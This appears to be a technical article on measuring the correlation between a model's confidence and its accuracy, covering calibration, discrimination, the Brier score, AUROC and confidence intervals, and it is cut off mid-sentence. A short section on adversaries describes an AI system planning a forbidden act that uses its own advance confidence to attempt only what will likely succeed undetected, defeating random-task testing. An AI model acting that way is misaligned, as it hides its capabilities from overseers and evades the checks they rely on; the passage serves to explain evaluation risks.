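# The correlation between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy: how to measure it, what it says about calibration and trust, and what an adversary can do with it

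## Confidence, correctness and the two questions asked of them

The confidence-accuracy correlation measures how strongly a model's confidence in its answers is associated with those answers being right. It applies to any system that reports its confidence with each answer, such as an image classifier that labels a photograph "frog" with probability 0.67, or a language model that names a capital city and gives its confidence as 80%. A user who has to act on such answers but cannot check them all wants to know how far to trust the reported confidence.

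*Confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being right. *Correctness* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Accuracy is the average correctness over many predictions. The correlation, written $r$, is the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, with each prediction as one data point. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive when right answers have higher confidence on average than wrong ones. Judging confidence requires a batch of predictions with known right answers. A single prediction is very weak evidence, since an answer with confidence 0.7 should be wrong fairly often.

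### Where confidence comes from

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for frog, cat and human become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network's answer is "frog". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes the largest probability, here 0.67, as the network's confidence. This number omits how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. An overview of calibration by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, gives the example of a car whose classifier returns "frog" at 60%. The car's decision to swerve ought to depend partly on whether the other 40% is assigned to "cat" or "human".

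Softmax outputs sum to one by construction, but this does not make them match how often the network is right. Checking whether it is right on two thirds of the images it labels with confidence 0.67 requires counting its correct predictions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the largest softmax probability to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but also called it "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation".

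A language model has no fixed list of answers. It writes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. If the $T$ tokens of an answer have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T$, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T.$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the $T$-th root of the product for an answer of $T$ tokens. This brings the example back to 0.9. The probability is still for one particular wording, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" split the probability of what a user would regard as one answer.

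Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which is possible for nearly any task and requires no access to the model's internals. Or they can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, use a variant that accounts for differences in wording. They collect the model's most likely answers, have a second model group those that mean the same, and use the combined probability of the largest group as the confidence.

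These sources can give quite different numbers for the same answer, and stated confidence alone varies with how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a bet that scored +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank a model's answers in much the same order. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, all below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance. The stated number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and in 26.8% of those the same model passed on the bet. Passing is inconsistent with being 90% sure, because the bet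 has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds.

Larger models may be steadier, but researchers also disagree about which source of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some studies that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probabilities, and others that favour agreement among samples. It shows that the ranking can change with how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are identical. An $r$ therefore describes a model together with a source of confidence and a prompt, and anyone who reports one should name all three.

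### Face value and ranking

One question about a classifier's confidence is whether a user can read it as the probability that an answer is correct. If so, the classifier is *calibrated*. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, gets about 80 right. Formally, calibration requires that $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$.

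Another user has answers with confidence 0.9 and others with confidence 0.6, and has time to check only half of them. This user needs the 0.9 answers to be correct more often than the 0.6 answers, but may not care if their actual accuracies are 70% and 40%. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the confidence values match the accuracy.

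A weather forecaster can have either property without the other. Suppose two forecasters work in a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100. Their answer every day is "rain tomorrow", and their confidence is the probability they give it. Forecaster A says 0.3 every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecaster B says 0.9 on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days B says 0.6, and it rains on 6. B is poorly calibrated, because it rains on only 60% of the 0.9 days and 10% of the 0.6 days. But a resident who carries an umbrella only on B's 0.9 days will have it on 24 of the 30 rainy days.

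Meteorologists have long distinguished *reliability* (calibration) from *resolution* (close to discrimination). In *The Attributes of Forecast Systems*, Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005) point out that a system that always forecasts the climate average is perfectly reliable but has no resolution. Their contrasting example is a system that forecasts "heavy snow" before rain and "light snow" before dry weather, which has high resolution but can seriously hurt a user who believes its forecasts.

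Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor separation. Anyone who has B's record can replace every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.6 with 0.1. The result, forecaster C, is calibrated and separates wet days from dry ones exactly as well as B did. This is *recalibration*, and it works as long as the weather and the forecaster keep behaving as they did in the record. Recalibration can't help A, who gave the same forecast every day and would have to learn something about the weather to tell wet days from dry ones.

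Many forecasters fall between A and C. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on forecasting tournaments, the psychologist Tetlock (2015) describes one who only ever gives probabilities of 0.6 or 0.4, and the events happen at those rates. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are dull, what Tetlock calls "minor shades of 'maybe'". Barbara Mellers, Tetlock's collaborator on the tournaments, said at the same seminar that the best forecasters beat the rest on both calibration and discrimination, but stood out most in discrimination, which Mellers considered more important.

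### The basic measures

*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. B's average forecast is 0.72 and it rains on 30% of days, so B is overconfident by 0.42. Guo and colleagues drew attention to the same fault in image classifiers. A small network designed in 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

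*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The best possible ECE is zero. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. Both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

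*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means complete separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, warns that it gives no information about reliability.

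For the three forecasters the measures come out as follows.

| Forecaster | Forecasts over 100 days | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | undefined |
| B | 0.9 on 40 days, 0.6 on 60 days | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.6 on 40 days, 0.1 on 60 days | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

$r$ is undefined for A because a correlation needs both quantities to vary. B has a worse Brier score than A, even though its forecasts carry far more information about the weather. Recalibration alone would give B the best score of the three.

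Language models show the same split. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on the 842 questions for which they had every kind of signal. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, much as forecaster A does. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing between the two by ECE would have meant picking the one that is worse at finding errors.

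Training can have the same effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for right answers minus the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, nearly all the model's stated confidences were in a narrow high range, and training mostly moved them from one high value to another. The model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

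A model's accuracy is not enough to answer either question. Two models that are each right 90% of the time differ a great deal in use if only one of them gives low confidence to its errors. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier language models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

### Why a positive correlation is necessary and not enough

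Both kinds of user want $r$ to be positive. Users who rank answers by confidence want this because a positive $r$ means that right answers have higher average confidence than wrong ones. Users who read confidence as the probability of being right want it because calibrated confidence that varies at all must correlate positively with correctness. For example, if answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time and answers at 0.6 are right 60% of the time, accuracy rises with confidence. If $r$ is zero or negative in a sample large enough to rule out chance, the confidence values cannot be calibrated. Preferring the more confident answers will not usually help either, though it can in odd distributions where averages and rank order disagree.

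A positive $r$ does not guarantee that confidence is useful. B has a respectable $r$ of 0.53, but when its confidence is 0.9, it is right only 60% of the time. The scores need not even be probabilities. *IUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to measure uncertainty in long generated texts, correlates the correctness of individual claims with the negative of an uncertainty score. On one benchmark the method's $r$ ranges from 0.38 for GPT-4o to 0.74 for Qwen2. These associations are real, but users could not read the probability that a claim is correct from the scores.

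A positive $r$ also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful to someone who only wants to rank answers. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) examines models that answer yes-or-no questions about brain scans. Suppose a model is always more confident in "yes" than in "no", and "yes" happens to be right more often in the scans at hand. Confidence then correlates with correctness. But if confidence depends only on the answer, it can't distinguish a correct "yes" from an incorrect one, and a rule that accepts only confident answers must accept either every "yes" or every answer.

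### Where an adversary comes in

Calibration and discrimination are both averages over a population of cases, but an adversary can choose cases rather than draw them at random. A perfectly calibrated classifier is still wrong on one in a hundred of the predictions it makes with 0.99 confidence, and an adversary can search for those errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) recalibrated its classifiers before searching for confident mistakes, so that the mistakes it found would not simply result from poor calibration.

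Confidence is worth attacking because people act on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that users tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. An adversary who can change the reported confidence can therefore influence which answers users check, without changing the answers themselves. Because accuracy stays the same, monitoring accuracy alone will not detect the attack.

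Other adversaries use the reported confidence as a source of information instead of trying to distort it. If a small change to the input lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.88, an attacker can infer that the change went in a useful direction, which they could not infer from the label alone. The more closely the confidence tracks the model's actual chance of error, the more an outsider can learn from it.

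An adversary can also use its own confidence. A person or AI system planning a forbidden act may be able to estimate beforehand how likely the attempt is to succeed. If this *in-advance confidence* correlates with success, the adversary can skip attempts that would probably fail and expose it. Its success rate on the attempts it makes will then be higher than its average over all tasks, which is the figure a test on randomly chosen tasks would give.

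## Computing the correlation

To compute $r$, an analyst needs a table with one row per prediction, giving the confidence and whether the answer was right. The two example classifiers below each made 1,000 predictions and got 800 right.

| Classifier | Confidence | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| A | 0.90 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| B | 0.90 | 250 | 65 | 185 |
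| B | 0.98 | 750 | 735 | 15 |

Classifiers A and B are both 80% accurate. B has the higher $r$, 0.78 against 0.25 for A, even though only A is calibrated.

### The test set and the record

The analyst should choose the test set before seeing any results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. On this view, the $r$ from a test set estimates the $r$ in that population, so the questions should resemble the ones the model will face in use, with a similar mix of easy and hard ones.

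A hundred predictions is about the least worth analysing. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy, including $r$. He tested whether people who scored high on a measure in their odd-numbered trials also scored high in their even-numbered ones. The correlation between halves averaged 0.42 with 50 trials in each half and 0.86 with 100. Even with 100 predictions, $r$ is quite uncertain. If A had made 100 predictions in the same proportions, a 95% interval for its $r$ would run from about 0.07 to 0.43.

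The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which is used to compare language models, has a suitable layout for the record. Each answer has its own row, with columns for the question, model, score, question category and, where a model answers the same question several times, attempt number. A study of confidence also needs a column for the confidence, preferably unrounded, since rounding creates ties.

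The confidence has to be for the same answer that the analyst grades. If a language model answers a question twice with some randomness, its confidence from the first run may be for a different answer than the one it gives in the second. If the confidence is meant to be a prediction made in advance, the model has to give it before working out the answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. They set the reasoning budget to zero for models that can reason before replying, since such a model could otherwise have solved the task in hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

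Feedback can also distort the correlation. Eyewitness researchers have used $r$ for decades, and Wixted and Wells (2017) report in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that telling witnesses who picked the wrong person that they picked the suspect raises their confidence by about a full standard deviation. The effect on correct witnesses is smaller, so the feedback weakens the relation between confidence and accuracy. With a language model, it is safest to collect the confidence before anything about the right answer enters the conversation.

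### Single predictions or whole questions

The default unit of analysis is the single prediction, because a user has to accept or reject each one. Some studies use the question instead. For example, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) correlates a model's stated confidence on each question with its accuracy on that question, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The two units can give very different results for the same model. Suppose that A's confidence depends only on the question, and that A has a 70% chance of being right on every question where its confidence is 0.7 and a 90% chance where it is 0.9. Over single predictions, $r$ is 0.25. If A answers every question ten times and the analyst correlates confidence with the share of right answers per question, $r$ rises to about 0.63, and it approaches 1 as the number of repeats grows. It rises because averaging reduces the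 random variation in individual answers, which confidence cannot predict.

The per-question $r$ is the better measure of whether a model's confidence tracks how hard each question is for it. But a user who receives one answer is also exposed to chance variation in that answer, and a per-question $r$ of 0.63 would make the model's confidence look far too reliable to this user. Reports should therefore state whether $r$ was computed per question or per answer, and the number of repeats, if any.

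### The formula

The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,Y)}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_Y}.$$

Here $F$ is confidence and $Y$ is correctness. $\mathrm{Cov}(F,Y)$ is their covariance, the average of $F \times Y$ minus the product of their averages. The standard deviations $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_Y$ measure how much confidence and correctness vary.

A's average confidence is 0.8, and each prediction is 0.1 away from it, so $\sigma_F = 0.1$. Correctness averages 0.8, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with frequency $p$ and 0 otherwise is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $\sigma_Y = \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. Only right answers contribute to the average of $F \times Y$, which is $(350 \times 0.7 + 450 \times 0.9)/1000 = 0.65$. The covariance is $0.65 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.01$, and

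$$r_A = \frac{0.01}{0.1 \times 0.4} = 0.25.$$

Because correctness has only two values, there is an equal form that is easier to interpret:

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{\sigma_F}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

$F$ is the classifier's confidence, and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the mean confidence of the right and wrong answers, respectively, and $p$ is accuracy. The average of $F \times Y$ is $pM_1$, and the average confidence is $pM_1 + (1-p)M_0$. The covariance is therefore $pM_1 - p\,[pM_1 + (1-p)M_0]$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)(M_1 - M_0)$. Dividing by the standard deviations, $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_Y = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives the correlation, $(M_1 - M_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}/\sigma_F$.

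For B, the right answers have a mean confidence of $(735 \times 0.98 + 65 \times 0.90)/800 = 0.9735$, and the wrong ones have $(15 \times 0.98 + 185 \times 0.90)/200 = 0.906$. The standard deviation of B's confidence is $0.08 \times \sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.0346$. So

$$r_B = \frac{0.9735 - 0.906}{0.0346} \times 0.4 = 0.78.$$

The same steps for A give $M_1 = 0.8125$ and $M_0 = 0.75$, and again 0.25.

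Some psychologists report the difference $M_1 - M_0$ by itself. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls it "discrimination", a narrower use of the word than the one here. The difference is nearly the same for both classifiers, 0.0625 for A and 0.0675 for B, although B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better. B's values all lie between 0.90 and 0.98, and a difference of 0.0675 is large within that range. Dividing by $\sigma_F$ accounts for this.

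Adding a constant to every confidence value, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change $r$. When a classifier uses only two values, $r$ does not depend on what they are, as long as the higher one stays higher. B would still have an $r$ of 0.78 if it gave 0.51 instead of 0.98 and 0.50 instead of 0.90.

*PiCSAR* (2025), a study of how to choose among a model's chains of reasoning, reports $r$ alongside a logistic regression, which estimates how much the log-odds of a right answer rise per unit of confidence. Unlike $r$, that slope depends on the scale of the confidence values. It is about 6.7 for A and 62 for B, because the gap in log-odds between the two confidence levels is 3.7 times as large for B, and B's levels are only 0.08 apart, against 0.2 for A. *PiCSAR* also found that confidence values are not comparable across models, which is a reason to compute $r$ separately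 for each model.

### Pearson or a rank measure

With more than two levels of confidence, $r$ depends on the spacing between them. The log of a token probability ranks answers the same way the probability does, but its correlation with correctness usually differs. Rank measures avoid this problem because they use only the order. The usual ones are Spearman's correlation, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma and AUROC, which differ mainly in how they treat ties.

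AUROC and gamma both start from pairs made up of one right answer and one wrong answer. A has $800 \times 200 = 160{,}000$ such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in $450 \times 150 = 67{,}500$ of them and the lower confidence in $350 \times 50 = 17{,}500$. The other 75,000 pairs are ties. AUROC counts each tie as half a success:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_A = \frac{67{,}500 + 37{,}500}{160{,}000} = 0.656.$$

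B has 135,975 pairs in the right order, 975 in the wrong order and 23,050 ties, so its AUROC is $(135{,}975 + 11{,}525)/160{,}000 = 0.922$.

Gamma discards the ties. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the sum of the two. For A, gamma is $50{,}000/85{,}000 = 0.59$.

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, where tied values get their average rank. It equals $r$ when confidence has only two levels.

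| Measure | A | B | Treatment of tied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ (Pearson) | 0.25 | 0.78 | none needed |
| Spearman | 0.25 | 0.78 | average rank |
| Gamma | 0.59 | 0.99 | dropped |
| AUROC | 0.656 | 0.922 | counted as half |

Dropping ties can make gamma very misleading on a coarse scale. Suppose a third classifier, also right on 800 of 1,000 predictions, gives confidence 0.5 to one wrong answer and 0.9 to everything else. No pair is in the wrong order, so gamma is a perfect 1. AUROC is 0.5025 and $r$ is 0.06, which better reflect that the classifier flagged only one of its 200 errors. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time* lists further criticisms of gamma, including that it ignores the size of differences in confidence and is unstable between two halves of the same test.

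Spearman's correlation cannot reach 1 when the confidence values have no ties, because correctness has only two values and so produces many ties. At 80% accuracy, it reaches only about 0.69 even when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC would be 1 in that case and is easier to explain, so there is little reason to prefer Spearman when answers are either right or wrong.

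The choice between $r$ and AUROC is less clear. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) criticise $r$ and gamma because both change with a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence, and they describe AUROC as free of this bias. Rahnev's later tests on data from people making two-way visual judgements support this only in part. Rahnev shortened each rating scale by one level, merging either the two lowest ratings or the two highest. Merging the two highest gave the higher average confidence of the two versions. It also gave a higher $r$, by 0.81 standard deviations, but AUROC was higher too, by 0.51. Gamma was lower, by 0.61.

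Adding 0.05 to every confidence value would have changed none of the three measures. They moved because merging levels removes distinctions between answers, and the effect depends on which distinctions are lost. A model that assigns 95% confidence to most of its answers loses information in the same way, and AUROC does not restore it. All three measures also rose when the task became easier. Rahnev advises reporting more than one measure, which takes almost no extra work once the table exists.

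Reporting both $r$ and AUROC is a sensible default. The correlation $r$ suits confidence values that are meant as probabilities and whose spacing is meaningful, and it also works with partial credit. AUROC is safer for comparing sources of confidence with different scales, such as token probabilities and stated percentages.

Verbal confidence ratings must be converted to numbers before $r$ can be computed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks models to choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). An analyst can code these by their midpoints, from 0.05 to 0.95, or as 1 to 10, and will get the same $r$ because the steps are equal. If the phrases covered unequal ranges, the two codings would give different values of $r$ but the same AUROC.

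### Partly right answers and refusals

Some answers are only partly right. A model asked for three moons of Jupiter may name two correctly, and many reading tests score an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. The covariance form of $r$ accepts any score between 0 and 1, so the moons answer can count as 0.67. Ordinary AUROC and the form with $M_1$ and $M_0$ do not work with partial scores, because both need answers sorted into right and wrong.

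The alternative is to count answers that score above a cut-off as right. This discards information and lets the analyst make a choice that can change the result, so the cut-off should be set before anyone computes $r$. But it may fit the confidence better, because a model that reports a 50% chance that its answer is right is not predicting a score of 0.5. If the prompt asked for the chance that all three moons are correct, correctness should be 1 only when all three are.

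Refusals can change $r$ even more. Suppose A also declined to answer another 200 questions, and the analyst enters them as wrong answers with confidence 0. Over the 1,200 rows, $r$ rises from 0.25 to 0.66, although A's confidence is no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When using $r$ to judge how far to trust the answers a model gives, the analyst should exclude refusals and report their number separately.

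Eyewitness research has a similar problem with witnesses who say the culprit is not in the lineup. Wixted and Wells recount that early studies pooled them with the witnesses who picked someone, and generally found an $r$ between 0 and 0.20. A 1995 meta-analysis of witnesses who did pick someone found about 0.41. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but confidence does track accuracy less closely among witnesses who pick no one, so pooling the groups understates the correlation that matters in court.

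Leaving refusals out can also distort $r$, because they are rarely a random sample. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six language models to match three short texts to three writers of known age and sex. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, 12 of them under a prompt that presented the texts as part of a college exam. Its $r$ is therefore based on a somewhat different mix of prompts than the $r$ of a model that always answered. If a model refuses mostly hard questions, its $r$ on the rest cannot be compared directly with the $r$ of a model that attempted everything.

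### An interval for $r$

The textbook interval uses the Fisher transformation. It takes $\operatorname{arctanh}(r)$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ predictions, and converts both ends back with $\tanh$. The Python library SciPy uses this method by default. For 1,000 predictions, the interval is 0.19 to 0.31 for A and 0.75 to 0.80 for B.

The method assumes that the two variables are jointly normal, which is never true when one of them is correctness. The bootstrap does not need this assumption. It draws 1,000 rows at random from the table, putting each row back after drawing it, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. It computes $r$ for the new table, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

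For A, the bootstrap interval is nearly the same as Fisher's. For B, it is about 0.73 to 0.82, nearly twice as wide as Fisher's. B's $r$ depends heavily on the 80 predictions that go against the overall pattern, 65 right answers at its lower confidence and 15 wrong ones at its higher confidence, and their number varies from one resample to the next. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average such as accuracy, but makes an exception for more complicated estimates, and $r$ is one of those.

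Drawing single rows is valid only if the rows are independent. Questions about the same passage are not independent, and neither are repeated answers to the same question. Miller measured how much such grouping changes the standard error of average scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

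The remedy is to draw whole groups. If the table has 200 passages with five questions each, every resample contains 200 passages drawn at random, each with all five of its rows. If it has ten answers to each of 100 questions, every resample contains 100 questions, each with all ten answers. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, tried both methods on the same comparisons of language models, and drawing whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider.

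*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a formula from survey statistics for judging the damage in advance. Grouping multiplies the variance of an average by the *design effect*,

$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1),$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group. For groups of five with $\rho = 0.3$ this is 2.2, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.2} \approx 1.5$. For $r$ the formula is only a rough guide, but it would widen A's interval to about 0.17 to 0.33.

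Whether a weak correlation counts as evidence can depend on how the rows are grouped. Lee reports an $r$ of 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 over 324 rows, with a p-value of 0.032. Each session matches three texts to three writers, so the rows come in groups of three, and within a group one mismatch forces another. Lee points out that the correlations ignore this dependence. If it made the standard error a tenth larger, the p-value would rise above 0.05.

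Drawing whole groups also requires enough groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 for the corresponding formulas, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal distribution, including those that adjust for grouping, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. An analyst with a dozen passages should probably collect more before worrying about the method.

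To compare two models on the same questions, it is better to compute the difference between their $r$ values within each resample than to check whether their separate intervals overlap. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and Miller shows that, for average scores, a paired comparison uses this shared difficulty to estimate the difference more precisely.

### When confidence does not vary

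If every prediction has the same confidence, $\sigma_F$ and the covariance are both zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. SciPy returns "not a number" and prints a warning. Replacing that result with 0 would be a mistake, since an $r$ of 0 means confidence varied but had no linear relation to correctness. $r$ is also undefined when every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

When a small sample is bootstrapped, $r$ can be undefined for many of the resamples. In a table of 20 predictions with a single error, about 36% of resamples will not contain the error, and $r$ is undefined for these because every prediction is correct. An interval computed from only the remaining resamples is not very trustworthy.

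A classifier's $r$ is limited when nearly all its predictions have the same confidence value. If a classifier with 80% accuracy gives one value to 99% of its predictions and a lower one to the remaining 1%, its $r$ cannot exceed 0.20, even if every low-confidence answer is wrong. A small standard deviation does not by itself limit $r$. Lee argues that a model like DeepSeek V4, whose stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, cannot produce a strong correlation, but B has a standard deviation of 3.5 points and an $r$ of 0.78. A report of $r$ should therefore give the share of predictions at the most common confidence value as well as the standard deviation.

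## What the correlation says about calibration, and how to check calibration itself

Classifier B has a higher $r$ than the calibrated classifier A, but only 26% of the answers to which B gives confidence 0.90 are correct. This is possible because $r$ does not depend on the average of the confidence values or on how widely they spread. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, depends on both of these as well as on $r$.

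### The correlation inside the Brier score

As before, $F$ is confidence, $Y$ is correctness, and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_Y$ are their standard deviations. Let $\mu_F$ be the average confidence and $\mu_Y$ the accuracy. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so

$$\text{Brier} = \mathrm{Var}(F-Y) + (\mu_F-\mu_Y)^2.$$

The variance of $F-Y$ is $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,Y)$, and the covariance is $r\sigma_F\sigma_Y$. The psychologist Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, used this form to analyse people's forecasts. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, regroups it so that no term can be negative:

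$$\text{Brier} = (\sigma_F-\sigma_Y)^2 + 2\sigma_F\sigma_Y(1-r) + (\mu_F-\mu_Y)^2.$$

A perfect score of zero therefore requires confidence and correctness to have the same spread, a correlation of 1, and the same average. The terms for the two classifiers are as follows.

| Classifier | Spread: $(\sigma_F-\sigma_Y)^2$ | Correlation: $2\sigma_F\sigma_Y(1-r)$ | Average: $(\mu_F-\mu_Y)^2$ | Brier score |
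|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.133 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.165 |

B's score is poor because its confidence values are bunched between 0.90 and 0.98, and because their average, 0.96, is well above its accuracy of 0.80. Imperfect correlation barely hurts the score. A classifier that gave every answer a confidence of 0.8 would score 0.160, slightly better than B.

The terms affect each other, so it would be a mistake to improve them one at a time. For example, spreading the confidence values further apart lowers the Brier score only if the extra spread separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose A's two confidence values moved from 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.6 and 1.0. The spread term would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, but the correlation term would double to 0.12, and the Brier score would worsen to 0.160.

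Yates asked 38 students and academics for the probability that the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. The variance of a typical person's forecasts was ten to eleven times what was needed to produce the difference between their average forecasts for wins and losses. Only nine of the 38 had a better Brier score than they would have had by forecasting 65% for every game, which was the share of games that home teams won.

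### The value of $r$ that calibration requires

Shifting or stretching A's confidence values would ruin its calibration but leave $r$ unchanged, so $r$ alone cannot show that a classifier is calibrated.

But calibration does fix the value of $r$ once the spread is known. In a calibrated classifier, answers with confidence $F$ are right with frequency $F$. The average of $F \times Y$ is then the same as the average of $F^2$, and accuracy is the same as average confidence. The covariance of $F$ and $Y$ is therefore the variance of $F$, and

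$$r = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_Y}.$$

For A this is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, which equals its actual $r$. So a calibrated classifier can have a low $r$ just because its confidence values are close together. This is partly why eyewitness researchers long disagreed about what their low correlations meant.

For B, $\sigma_F/\sigma_Y$ is only 0.087, about a ninth of its $r$ of 0.78, so B's correlation is too high for it to be calibrated. A calibrated classifier with that $r$ and 80% accuracy would need confidence values with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so it would have to give some of its answers very low confidence.

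### Potential skill and actual skill

Shifting and stretching the confidence values can remove much of the Brier score without affecting $r$. The best choice makes average confidence equal to accuracy and the standard deviation equal to $r\sigma_Y$, assuming $r$ is positive. With these values the formula gives

$$\sigma_Y^2(1-r)^2 + 2r\sigma_Y^2(1-r) = \sigma_Y^2(1-r^2).$$

For A the result is 0.150, so linear recalibration gains nothing. For B it is 0.063. The best line for B is $9F - 7.84$, which maps 0.90 to 0.26 and leaves 0.98 unchanged. Recalibration changes neither B's answers nor its $r$, but B now has a much better Brier score than A.

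Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, use the same result to compare forecasts of solar power. The error left after the best linear recalibration depends only on the correlation and the variability of the outcomes, so they can calculate it without recalibrating the forecasts. From a set of 32,400 forecasts, they compared the one with the smallest squared error and the one with the smallest absolute error. The first had 36.1% less error than a simple reference forecast, and the second had 33.7% less. After linear recalibration, the reductions would have been 36.4% and 36.1%, which suggests that the two forecasts contained about the same information on different scales.

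A *skill score* expresses a Brier score relative to the constant forecast that always gives the overall accuracy. It is $1 - \text{Brier}/\sigma_Y^2$, so zero means no better than the constant. Murphy (1988) split such scores into the squared correlation and penalties for two kinds of bias:

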